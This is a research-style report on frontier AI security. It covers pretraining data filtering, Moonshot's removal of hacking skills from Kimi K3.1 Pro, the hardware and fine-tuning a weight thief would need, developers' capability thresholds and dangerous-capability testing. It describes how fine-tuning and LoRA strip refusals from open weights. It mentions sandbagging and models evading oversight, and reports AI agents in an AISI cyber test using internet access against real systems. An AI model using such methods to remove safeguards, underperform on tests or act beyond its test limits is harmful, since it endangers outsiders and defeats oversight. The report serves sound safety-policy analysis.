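A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of them, they searched the pretraining documents for keywords connected with dangerous biology, which flagged about 8% of the documents. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document. In a milder one, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

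The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

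This is the strongest resistance to fine-tuning in the studies discussed here, but the attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, far less than Anthropic's 1% rule allows for. The cost of training a given model grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so 1% of the cost would have covered 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as the attack used. However, an attacker might struggle to find that much relevant text. The experiment's dataset contained 24,453 documents, and the team trained the model on it twice.

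The experiment also measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for what a weapon-maker would need to know. Weapons work requires other abilities too, such as planning and using tools.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it along with the question. The filtered models did well on a test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. A further safeguard could make models worse at this, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That is true of a simple fact, but it is less reassuring if the document is a difficult paper that the reader cannot follow and the model can explain.

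For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect it to the model only for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

Removing only part of the training data on a subject seems to do little to reduce a model's ability in it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this cut. The same facts probably appear in many documents, so a model can learn them from the half that remains.

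### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), a commentator who summarises the company's findings in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

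The company then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57 points over K3, and the removal erased about a sixth of that gain. Much of the skill evidently came from learning to program well, which Moonshot did not want to undo. The removal also came late, after K3 had already been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1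 Pro Tech Blog* says the new model was built by training K3 further, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data before training began.

In Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By that standard, the removal made a difference. The unfiltered Kimi would have been ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but the released version is behind it.

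The 81% is for the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone with the weights can train it on hacking material, but it is unknown how many of the lost 9.5 points this would recover. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that such training adds little to a model whose general skills are weak. But Kimi's general skills are much stronger, and the attacker would only be restoring what the developer took out.

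### What else a thief needs

A thief needs hardware to run the stolen weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Forkast, a news site, puts the download at 1.4 terabytes, or about half a byte per weight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips for running the model. The server is expensive, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or a university department could afford one. It doesn't need an internet connection, so a thief could run the model without anyone outside noticing.

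Fine-tuning every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training program has to store extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In the *TamperBench* experiments, LoRA attacks were almost as effective as full fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.81 compared with 0.82.

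A thief also needs software that splits a very large model across many chips and runs it at a useful speed. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published parts of its own software with K3, along with tools for running AI agents. Somebody who steals a closed model has to steal the developer's software too or write a replacement. To make this harder, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to restrict knowledge of training techniques and settings to the staff who needed it, so that the loss of one secret would not give away the rest.

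The skill and data required depend on what the thief wants. A few dozen examples and a ready-made tool may be enough to remove refusals. To add ability, OpenAI's researchers used company datasets that no outsider has, and they noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers.

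But only one person has to do the fine-tuning. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, which others can use without knowing how to train a model. If a thief released a stolen model in this form, the main obstacle left for everyone else would be paying for the hardware, which they could share or rent.

### Open-weight models as evidence about theft

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets what a thief would otherwise have to steal. Open-weight models are therefore the best available evidence about what happens after a theft. Fine-tuning clearly removes their refusals, whichever developer trained the model, and research on defences has not changed that. There is no obvious reason to expect a closed model's refusals to be harder to remove, since closed developers use much the same training methods.

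Open-weight models are weaker evidence of how much harm a stolen frontier model would do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. If nobody has caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model, that may be because those models were not yet good enough.

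Developers also choose which models to publish, and may weaken them first. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its own fine-tuning attack failed to bring the model up to the High capability threshold, and Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro because the weights were going to be public. A closed developer has less reason to weaken a model, because it can sell a dangerous ability to trusted customers and use filters to keep it from everyone else. A thief could therefore get a model that its developer would not have published.

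In other respects, open releases make theft look more dangerous than it is. They come with instructions and working software, and thousands of people immediately start looking for ways to alter the model and share what they find. A thief who keeps the weights secret has to work out alone how to run and alter an unfamiliar system.

The gap between open and closed models also limits how long a stolen model stays more capable than the models anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI had earlier estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The invented example in the previous section assumed that a stolen copy stays dangerous for five years. If open models caught up after six months, the extra risk from theft would fall from 1.25 actor-years to 0.125, or from 250 to 25 if the thief published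 the weights. This wouldn't be very reassuring, because the extra risk would fall only once everybody could download an equally dangerous model. Six months might also be long enough for a thief to use the model to find flaws in widely used software and exploit them before anyone with a weaker model had found and fixed them.

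## Where developers set the capability thresholds

Each developer decides for itself which abilities would make a stolen or jailbroken model seriously dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research. They agree less on other abilities, most visibly hacking, for which Anthropic has no threshold.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat. Helping a novice make a known biological weapon is High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one is Critical. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

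OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for abilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm, the harm must be severe, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies five others as "Research Categories", which have neither level. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use.

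In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the existing Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for risks that are significant but not severe. The first of the two TCLs so far concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second concerns "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to find out and use facts about its own situation. At either kind of level, Google assesses how much risk remains after its safeguards. At a CCL, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the deployment is acceptably safe.

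Anthropic has four thresholds in version 3.4: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It calls them "capability or usage" thresholds. The misalignment threshold depends on usage, since it applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps train its successor, but not in a homework app.

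The table shortens the thresholds. For Anthropic, it lists only the measures the company plans to take itself, not the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. SL means a security level on RAND's five-step scale, and SL2+ is Google's own addition, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state hackers. The loss-of-control tiers come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document on legal compliance.

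| Domain | Developer and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons and use them | ASL-3 protections or better |
| | Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
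| | OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| | Google, TCL | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Misuse safeguards; adequate security |
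| | Google, CCL | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Misuse safeguards with a safety case; SL2+ |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | None | None |
| | OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before outside release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
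| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt, as above |
| | Google, CCL | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Misuse safeguards with a safety case; SL2+ |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, externally reviewed reports |
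| | OpenAI, High | Has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | A halt, as above |
| | Google, acceleration CCL | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety case for outside release and risky internal use; SL3 |
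| | Google, automation CCL | Replaces any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with SL4 |
| Misalignment | Anthropic | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | A public account of abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
| | OpenAI | No High or Critical level; three largely exploratory loss-of-control tiers | Safeguards chosen case by case |
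| | Google, TCL | Could evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control | Regular risk assessments, with more safeguards if needed |
| Manipulation | Anthropic | None | None |
| | OpenAI | No High or Critical level; still exploratory | Mainly monitoring after release |
| | Google, exploratory CCL | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result | Misuse safeguards with a safety case; SL2+ |

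A model that was very good at hacking but ordinary in every other respect would trigger formal safeguards at OpenAI and Google, but not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other harms elsewhere, for instance through its rules for customers. It can still restrict such a model, but it has not said in advance at what point it would.

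The size of harm that counts as catastrophic also varies, even between two OpenAI documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices.

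### A weapons threshold, clause by clause

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies to AI systems that can "significantly help" certain people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic describes the people as "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", for example a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This includes both a software engineer with no laboratory experience and a microbiology graduate, although the microbiologist starts much closer to making a working weapon. Anthropic does not say how many people or how much money the group may have. It is more specific about new weapons, for which it describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes.

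Taken literally, "create/obtain and deploy" means that a model must help with both stages to cross the threshold. A model that could teach someone to grow a bacterium but could not help them spread it would stay below the threshold. "Obtain" includes theft and purchase, so a model might cross the threshold by helping people get a weapon that somebody else made.

The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Version 3.4 no longer gives the figures for deaths and damage that Anthropic used in 2023. It describes catastrophic risk as the most severe harm AI might do, such as a threat to human existence or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A homemade chemical weapon could hardly cause harm that severe, so either "catastrophic" has a milder meaning in the threshold or the threshold covers almost no chemical weapons. Anthropic's standard for new weapons is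 clearer, since it requires consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

"Significantly" is the hardest word to apply, because Anthropic does not say whether it refers to the relative increase in the chance of success, the share of people who succeed or the number of extra successful attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 determined graduates would succeed alone and five in 1,000 would succeed with the model. Success would be five times as likely, but 995 of the 1,000 would still fail. The model would add an average of 0.04 successful attacks if ten people tried and 40 if 10,000 tried.

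Any claim about how much a model helps also needs a baseline, meaning the situation without the model. OpenAI compares its weapons threshold with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best available models are those of 2023, but its sentence on known weapons gives no baseline.

This omission matters because AI tools keep improving. If testers compared each new model with whatever was already on sale, each might add only a little, and the industry could go from harmless to very dangerous models without any of them crossing the threshold. Comparing models with the tools available on a fixed date avoids this. But it also makes the threshold easier to cross each year, even for a model that adds nothing to what its rivals already offer.

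In version 2.2, the corresponding threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has likewise made these a Research Category, and explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get. Google's thresholds still cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

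Anthropic is concerned that a model that is very good at AI research could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly, even if the model itself cannot hurt anyone directly. The relevant threshold covers any field in which fast progress could upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only AI research, where it expects models to be strong and progress to be easier to measure.

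A model can meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. Gains from more staff or chips would not count as automation. This second route also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to accelerate progress further.

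"Twice the normal rate" is easy to misread because progress in AI multiplies. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. A second normal year multiplies the result by nine again. Doubled progress packs both years into one:

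9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute

The answer is 81 rather than 18 because the second year builds on the first.

Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace. By the same figures, if AI doubled the speed at which researchers find better methods while the supply of chips grew as usual, a year would bring three times the computing power and nine times the efficiency. That is 27 times the effective compute, or 18 months of normal progress. To reach 81 times with the same chips, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. AI could therefore transform a laboratory's daily work well before the company reached this threshold.

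OpenAI sets its Critical threshold much higher, at five times the 2024 pace of AI progress. Its example is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its successor o3, made in about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a full year at that pace would multiply effective compute by 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000. OpenAI's High threshold is far lower, but it is defined by how much help each researcher gets, not by the pace of progress. Google does not quantify "substantially accelerating".

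Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April, Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that this could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of AI progress. The company called this a clarification, although the policy's list of changes also mentions "some substantive changes" to match the original intention.

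The July revision settled whether the threshold is met when AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools bring it back to normal, the tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. Under version 3.4, this does not meet the threshold. The pace must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic argues that steady progress will most likely continue in such a case, while the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

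That is a good reason if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but a weaker one for deciding how closely to guard the weights. A thief with plenty of chips would not have the developer's shortage and would get the full benefit of a model that doubles research speed.

Setting a numerical threshold has not ended disagreement about whether models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report imply an acceleration of 1.97. In the footnote's example, that would mean about 76 times the effective compute instead of 81. According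 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The words "or expect" soon became important because Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. Zinner quotes this statement from a stock-market filing of 10 November.

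### Compute, capability or risk

A developer or a legislator could also tie safeguards to the amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer knows how much computation a training run will use before it begins, and an inspector can check the amount without judging how dangerous the model is.

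But training compute becomes a weaker indicator of ability every year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which would put an equally dangerous model under both legal limits. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can now produce new abilities with less training than before. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine. In 2024, for example, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.

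A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, but it doesn't account for how many people would misuse the capability or how well safeguards would stop them. A risk threshold accounts for both because it limits the probability of a harm of a given size. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries already set limits of this kind.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), AI governance researchers Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to set its capability thresholds. It would base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough.

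An invented example shows how this would put a number on "significantly help". A developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. It guesses that 20 people a year will seek help with such an attack and that its safeguards will stop 95% of them, which leaves one. The model may then raise that person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards stop 99.5%, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000, so better safeguards justify releasing a more capable model.

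The number is only as reliable as the guess of 20 attackers. If the true figure is 200, the permitted increase falls to 1 in 100,000. There are few past cases from which to estimate how many people will try, how often they will succeed or how many of them a filter will stop. A developer under pressure to release could also choose favourable guesses, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong. But even a developer that sets a capability threshold by instinct makes some judgement about these quantities, and writing the assumptions down would let others challenge them one at a time.

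Current policies already use the language of risk. Google defines its weapons and cyber CCLs by "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A capability test alone cannot show that a model has reached such a level, because someone must also estimate who would use the model and what would result. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither company's thresholds include an acceptable probability of harm.

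### How vague the wording is

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that "meaningful counterfactual assistance" leaves unclear whether a model reaches High in biology when it enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or only when it enables all of them. In cybersecurity, it objects to the word "automating", since a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. Its sharpest criticism is of the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase would fit any level of danger, so it does not specify how much protection High requires.

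Developers defend their approach mostly by pointing to how fast the field changes. When Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, it said they might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It later found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". It now asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, but admits that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk is still developing.

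This is a convincing reason to leave the tests open, since last year's biology exam may be useless once every model can pass it. It is a much weaker reason to leave gaps in the thresholds themselves. A baseline year, a share of novices and a number of deaths do not go out of date when a better test appears, and OpenAI and Google show that a company can at least state a baseline.

But exact wording also has risks. The most precise threshold in Anthropic's first policy was the 50% pass mark for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. The company later decided that a model at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

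### Thresholds that moved

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead only to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were. Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for replication.

OpenAI also demoted replication to a Research Category in 2025 because, it said, its account of the threat was not mature enough. It says it may promote the ability again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so a dangerous ability that is hard to measure gets no threshold, however severe the harm might be.

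Anthropic's thresholds for AI research changed even more. The company added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research.

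The timing raises the suspicion that a developer moves a threshold when its models get close to it. The July 2026 revision, which excluded one way of crossing the acceleration threshold, took effect a week before the date for which METR thought a crossing plausible. But Anthropic declared that threshold met four months later, though it could have waited for clearer evidence. It had also promised sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the entry-level threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The record fits a company struggling to define a new danger at least as well as one avoiding its own rules, although the company that revises the threshold would also bear the burden of crossing it.

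Some changes have made thresholds easier to reach. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post whose author thought the danger levels seemed high. No tester could have confirmed that a model met this requirement. Version 2 of the framework requires such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

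OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its original categories, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the risk would instead be handled through rules for how its models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, presented the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The critic who found the High thresholds vague agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive people.

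OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some logic, because an influence operation takes time and many messages, so the developer may notice it and close the accounts. A test before release can show only that a model argues well. But monitoring would not help if someone stole the weights. Google recommends only SL2+ security for a model that reaches its manipulation CCL, because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation as a risk again, but OpenAI has not yet defined any levels for it.

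## How developers test whether a model has reached a threshold

Testers can't directly measure whether a model "significantly helps" people make a weapon, because that would mean letting them try, so they measure related abilities, such as answering virology questions or doing harmless laboratory work. The developer then has to judge what the results imply about the real danger.

### From a threat model to a judgement

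Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and where they would get stuck. The sticking points determine what is worth testing. If amateurs can find instructions online but usually fail at the practical work, a model's high score on a written exam is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make a convincing case that it had covered the most likely and most serious threat models and left out none that carried substantial risk.

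Developers next run quick screening tests, often multiple-choice questions that a program can mark in minutes. In 2023 Anthropic considered running more thorough tests for certain risks only if a model did well on a simple one. In the harder tests, a model may have to write long answers, correct laboratory protocols or break into a mock computer network.

Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists question the model at length and try to get real help with a dangerous task. A virologist may notice that a plausible plan would fail at one step, which an automatic grader could miss. Red-teamers also try to get past a finished product's refusals and filters, but that tests the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. The most expensive step is an uplift trial, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without.

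METR (2026) judged the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly from a task about training a small language model quickly, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said that it was uncertain about this.

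### Testing what a thief could get out of the model

If testers use the model that customers get, its refusals can hide the ability they are looking for, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss on the biology test described earlier. Anthropic called such results false negatives in 2023. In 2024 it told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and therefore to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities.

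Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company used one to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers normally leave out the safeguards that come with released models when they test cybersecurity capabilities.

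Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and removing refusals is one part of it. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's testers had to fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with expert prompts, further fine-tuning and scaffolding. Anthropic limited this to methods available to a "moderately resourced group" without confidential information or large amounts of custom software, although a rival laboratory that stole the weights could do more.

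Google allows for the possibility that others will put much more effort than its testers into drawing out a model's abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to work much harder than Google at using models for that purpose. It can therefore use its own rate of research progress as evidence of what a model can do, but it has no similar evidence for biological weapons because it does not develop them.

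Testing a model's capabilities under realistic conditions can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents the internet access a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits protect outsiders but give the agents less freedom than an attacker's agents would have.

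### Uplift trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift," a term in AI safety research, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They then compare how well each group does.

In 2024, Anthropic described an ideal comparison for its weapons threshold. Participants would have funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. One group would use the unrestricted model, and a control group would use the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic admitted that this was hard to do in practice. Real trials are shorter, use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and cannot limit the control group to what was online in 2023.

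*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on work of this kind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of the process of building a virus from genetic material, and access to language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks. Participants with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

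*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

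The two trials' results are compatible if models help much more with reading, planning and analysis than with the manual skill of laboratory work. This difference matters for the weapons threshold because a person who can plan a weapon still has to make it. But both trials used models from around 2025, so a null result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Zhang also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not using the models' full capabilities. This is partly realistic if a developer is worried about amateurs, who would have the same trouble. But people get better at using models, and an agent that carries out a whole task needs less skill from its user. A trial can therefore underestimate the uplift the same model will give a year later.

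A small trial can also fail to produce a statistically significant result when the effect is large. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 76 people in each group, and each person has a 5% chance of succeeding without the model and a 10% chance with it. The model doubles the chance of success, but the researchers would expect only about four successes in the group without it and eight in the group with it. They would find a statistically significant difference in roughly one trial in five. To detect it in four trials out of five, they would need about 430 people in each group.

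*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial that came closer to that size. Its researchers randomly divided 527 red teams among three groups, or about 176 in each if the groups were equal. 67 specialists assessed the work without knowing which group had produced it. Uplift was below the paper's threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology was the area of least concern, although most developers worry about it more.

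The same paper compares earlier trials. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. In a later trial, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. The tasks may have differed, so these figures do not form a reliable trend.

A developer can also give the control group a rival's model instead of ordinary internet access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the open-weight model Kimi K3 did. This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of other available models. The trial covered only one virus and its result was not statistically significant, so Beam's developer treated it as one piece of evidence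 among several. Even a clear result would not show whether both models were dangerous.

### The safety buffer of 2023

Tests take time, and a model can improve between one test and the next. In its first policy, Anthropic therefore set its warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. It also committed to testing its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.

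Let D be the effective compute at which danger begins. The alarm then sounds at D/6, or about 0.17D. In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm at one test and grows fourfold before the next:

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

The alarm now sounds while the model is still below the danger level. But suppose someone then finds a better way to fine-tune the model or connect it to tools, and that this is worth a factor of two:

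2 × 0.67D ≈ 1.33D

The model is now a third past the danger level, so the buffer has failed. Dividing the buffer by the interval between tests gives the margin that was left, 6/4 = 1.5, so any later improvement of more than 1.5 times takes the model past the danger level. That margin also had to cover any training done during testing.

More frequent tests would leave a larger safety margin. With a test at every doubling, the model could reach at most 0.33D before a test triggered the alarm, and a further factor of two would bring it only to 0.67D. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous levels might require more frequent tests or a larger buffer.

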